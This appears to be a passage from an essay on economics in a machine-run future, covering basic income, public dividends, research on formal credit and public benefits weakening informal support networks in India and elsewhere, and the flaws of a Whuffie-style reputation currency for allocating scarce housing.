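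Support could take several forms, which differ in who can take it away. A donor can stop giving at any time, so recipients have reason to flatter him, as Louis XIV's courtiers did. A basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, depends on lawmakers, as does a public dividend, which is paid from something the public owns. Alaska has paid a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and the governor cut it sharply in 2016. Residents could protest and vote, as people with a right can, but they still lost the money.

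A personal share in the machines would be harder to take away and might come with a vote on how to run them. Trammell argues that only spreading ownership would spread power as well as income. But people could sell their shares and leave their children with nothing, so he suggests governments might have to limit how fast people spend down what they own. Small investors also tend to earn lower returns than large ones, so equal shares might not stay equal for long.

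A right also has little value unless people can enforce it. Some scholars think democracy spread because factory owners needed workers, who could organize and strike. Trammell thinks citizens could keep some influence after losing the power to strike because they could still cause destruction. This would be an unpleasant basis for a welfare system, and one reader of his essay replied that people could do little to threaten a state run largely by machines. It would be safer to establish the right while owners still need workers.

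A right to an income helps gift exchange mainly by giving everybody something to give. A woman who lives on her neighbor's charity can't easily invite him to dinner, because she would be serving him food he gave her. If she has her own income, she can return his invitation.

Delaflor's *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one* proposes guaranteeing food, shelter, health care and energy to everyone, whether or not they work, and keeping these things outside the competitive economy. People would still work if they wanted achievement, meaning or status. The kula similarly separated prestige from food, so a man who lost a famous armshell to a rival still had his yams to eat.

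Shelter and energy are hard to classify as either survival goods or goods people compete for. People would still compete for the house on the headland, and the town could guarantee light and heat but not enough electricity for every resident to run a thousand AI agents. Somebody would have to decide how much of each counts as necessary for survival, and people would argue about it as the town grew richer.

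The town would also have to choose between handing out goods and money. In Song's model, recipients are at least as well off with money, since they can buy the same goods or something they prefer. But handing out goods is the cheapest way to make sure everyone actually has a minimum.

### Would neighbors still need one another?

If everyone has enough, neighbors no longer have to lend one another rice or money. A similar change, on a much smaller scale, has already happened in Indian villages where formal lenders began offering small loans. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) covers 75 villages in Karnataka, in southern India. A lender planned to enter all 75 but had reached only 43 when a financial crisis stopped it. The researchers asked villagers in 2006 and again in 2012 whom they visited, prayed with, lent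 to and asked for advice.

The chance of a tie between any two households was 11 percent lower in the villages that got the lender. In the city of Hyderabad, where another lender randomly chose which 52 of 104 neighborhoods to enter first, the chance was 22 percent lower in those 52. The gap remained two years after lending had stopped everywhere. Each estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but both are in the same direction, and the random choice in Hyderabad makes it unlikely that local conditions explain the gap there.

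Even households that were unlikely to borrow from the lender lost ties to one another. In Karnataka, an existing tie between two such households was 5.8 percentage points less likely to survive if the lender came to their village. These households also borrowed less from friends, by about half the average in villages the lender didn't enter. Ties based on advice weakened along with those based on money.

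Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which people maintain many friendships at once just by going to the tea shop. The chance that two people keep a tie depends on the product of their efforts to socialize. If everyone goes on 80 percent of evenings, independently of one another, any two people will both be there on $0.8^2=64$ percent of evenings. If the borrowers then start staying home more, the others find the tea shop less worthwhile and cut back to 70 percent. Two non-borrowers now meet on only 49 percent of evenings.

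This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not observe the tea shops. They could more easily measure the effect on people's security. In Hyderabad, when households unlikely to borrow lost 100 rupees of income, they cut their non-food spending by about 6 rupees in the neighborhoods with later access and 13 rupees in those with earlier access. The households in the earlier-access neighborhoods had lost some of their informal insurance without gaining a formal replacement.

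The town could avoid this loss by giving everyone the same guarantee, but that would not bring people back to the tea shop. Savings accounts have had better social effects. In Nepal, people who received them were less likely to lose existing ties and more likely to form new ones. In Kenya, the accounts led people to give one another more money. Having something to spare may strengthen ties even when owing money to a lender weakens them.

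Public payments are a closer comparison than loans. Nikolov and Bonci (2020), in *Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?*, reviewed studies of how much private support from relatives and friends fell when governments stepped in:

| Public program | Median fall in private support | Largest fall found |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to the poor | 46% | 88% |
| Pensions | 27% | 92% |
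| Other insurance | 21% | 91% |

The percentages roughly measure how much private support falls as a share of the public benefit. At the median for aid to the poor, someone who receives $100 from the government gets $46 less from relatives and is still $54 better off. The relatives keep the $46, which may be a relief if they are poor too.

The results varied widely. Five of the 14 pension studies found little or no displacement, or could not measure it precisely. One study in Nepal found that public support made people more likely to receive private help. The effects are generally smaller in rich countries, perhaps because public support replaced much of the private help there long ago. An American study estimated that private help fell by 12 cents for each dollar of public welfare.

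Relatives may also give less without stopping altogether. In the studies of aid to the poor, the chance of receiving any private support fell by a median of only about 3 percentage points. Relatives who send less money can still keep in regular contact.

A pension's effect on family giving also depends on why people give. If a son sends money because his mother is poor, he will send less when she gets a pension. But if he is partly repaying her for looking after his children, the pension strengthens her bargaining position, and he may have to offer more. Machines could weaken both motives by supporting the mother and minding the children. Affection and habit would remain, but we can't tell from these studies how long relatives who needed nothing from one another would keep giving presents.

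### Could reputation buy a house?

In Cory Doctorow's 2003 novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, people don't need money to survive. They have a reputation score called Whuffie, which rises and falls with other people's opinion of them. Anyone can check anyone else's score, and a high one helps people get the comforts and cooperation that are still scarce.

A score like this is hard to use as a currency. Suppose Nora has 500 points and wants the house on the headland. If she keeps her points after moving in, she can use them to claim the next good house as well, and so can everyone else with 500 points. The score ranks the applicants but sets no price. If she has to spend the points, either her neighbors must think less of her because she bought a house, or the score stops measuring what they think and becomes ordinary money that people earn by being popular.

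Stack Overflow's reputation score works partly like a currency. Users earn points when others approve of their answers, and can spend some as a bounty to draw attention to a question. The points are worth having because other users want them too. They can't pay for the electricity that runs the site's computers, because an electricity company has no use for them. A landowner whom everybody already admires would also have little reason to accept them.

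Reputation scores can also diverge from merit. Giving Wikipedia editors barnstars at random led to further awards for them, and if the first barnstar had also brought a better house with room for parties, the winners would probably have pulled ahead faster. In a 2016 column for the magazine *Locus*, Doctorow himself argued that a reputation economy would be even more unequal than one based on money.

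People would also be tempted to manipulate their scores. Praise is easy to give, so twenty friends could raise one another's scores every morning. The town could limit each resident to ten votes a month, but the friends could still give all their votes to one another while collecting votes from other people. One person could create fake accounts and use AI to give each a convincing history of good deeds.

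Even honest scores would distribute land badly. Suppose people could spend points only on land and could not sell them. In Song's model, each person's share of the land would then equal their share of the points. If ten stars held 80 percent of the town's points, they would each get 8 percent of the land, and the other 990 residents would get about 0.02 percent each. Song found that points produce the greatest total benefit when people receive them in proportion to how much they value the scarce good. A disabled man whom few people know may care more about living near the clinic than a popular singer does.

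Linking goods to reputation would also make reputation a less reliable sign of esteem, because much of what looked like esteem would be fear. If Nora could lose her house over a bad rating, a neighbor could threaten to give her one, and she would have to be pleasant to him whatever she thought of him.

The town could avoid most of these problems by giving every resident the same number of points each year and letting them bid for weeks in the house on the headland. Someone who loved the sea could save up for August, whether or not anyone liked him.
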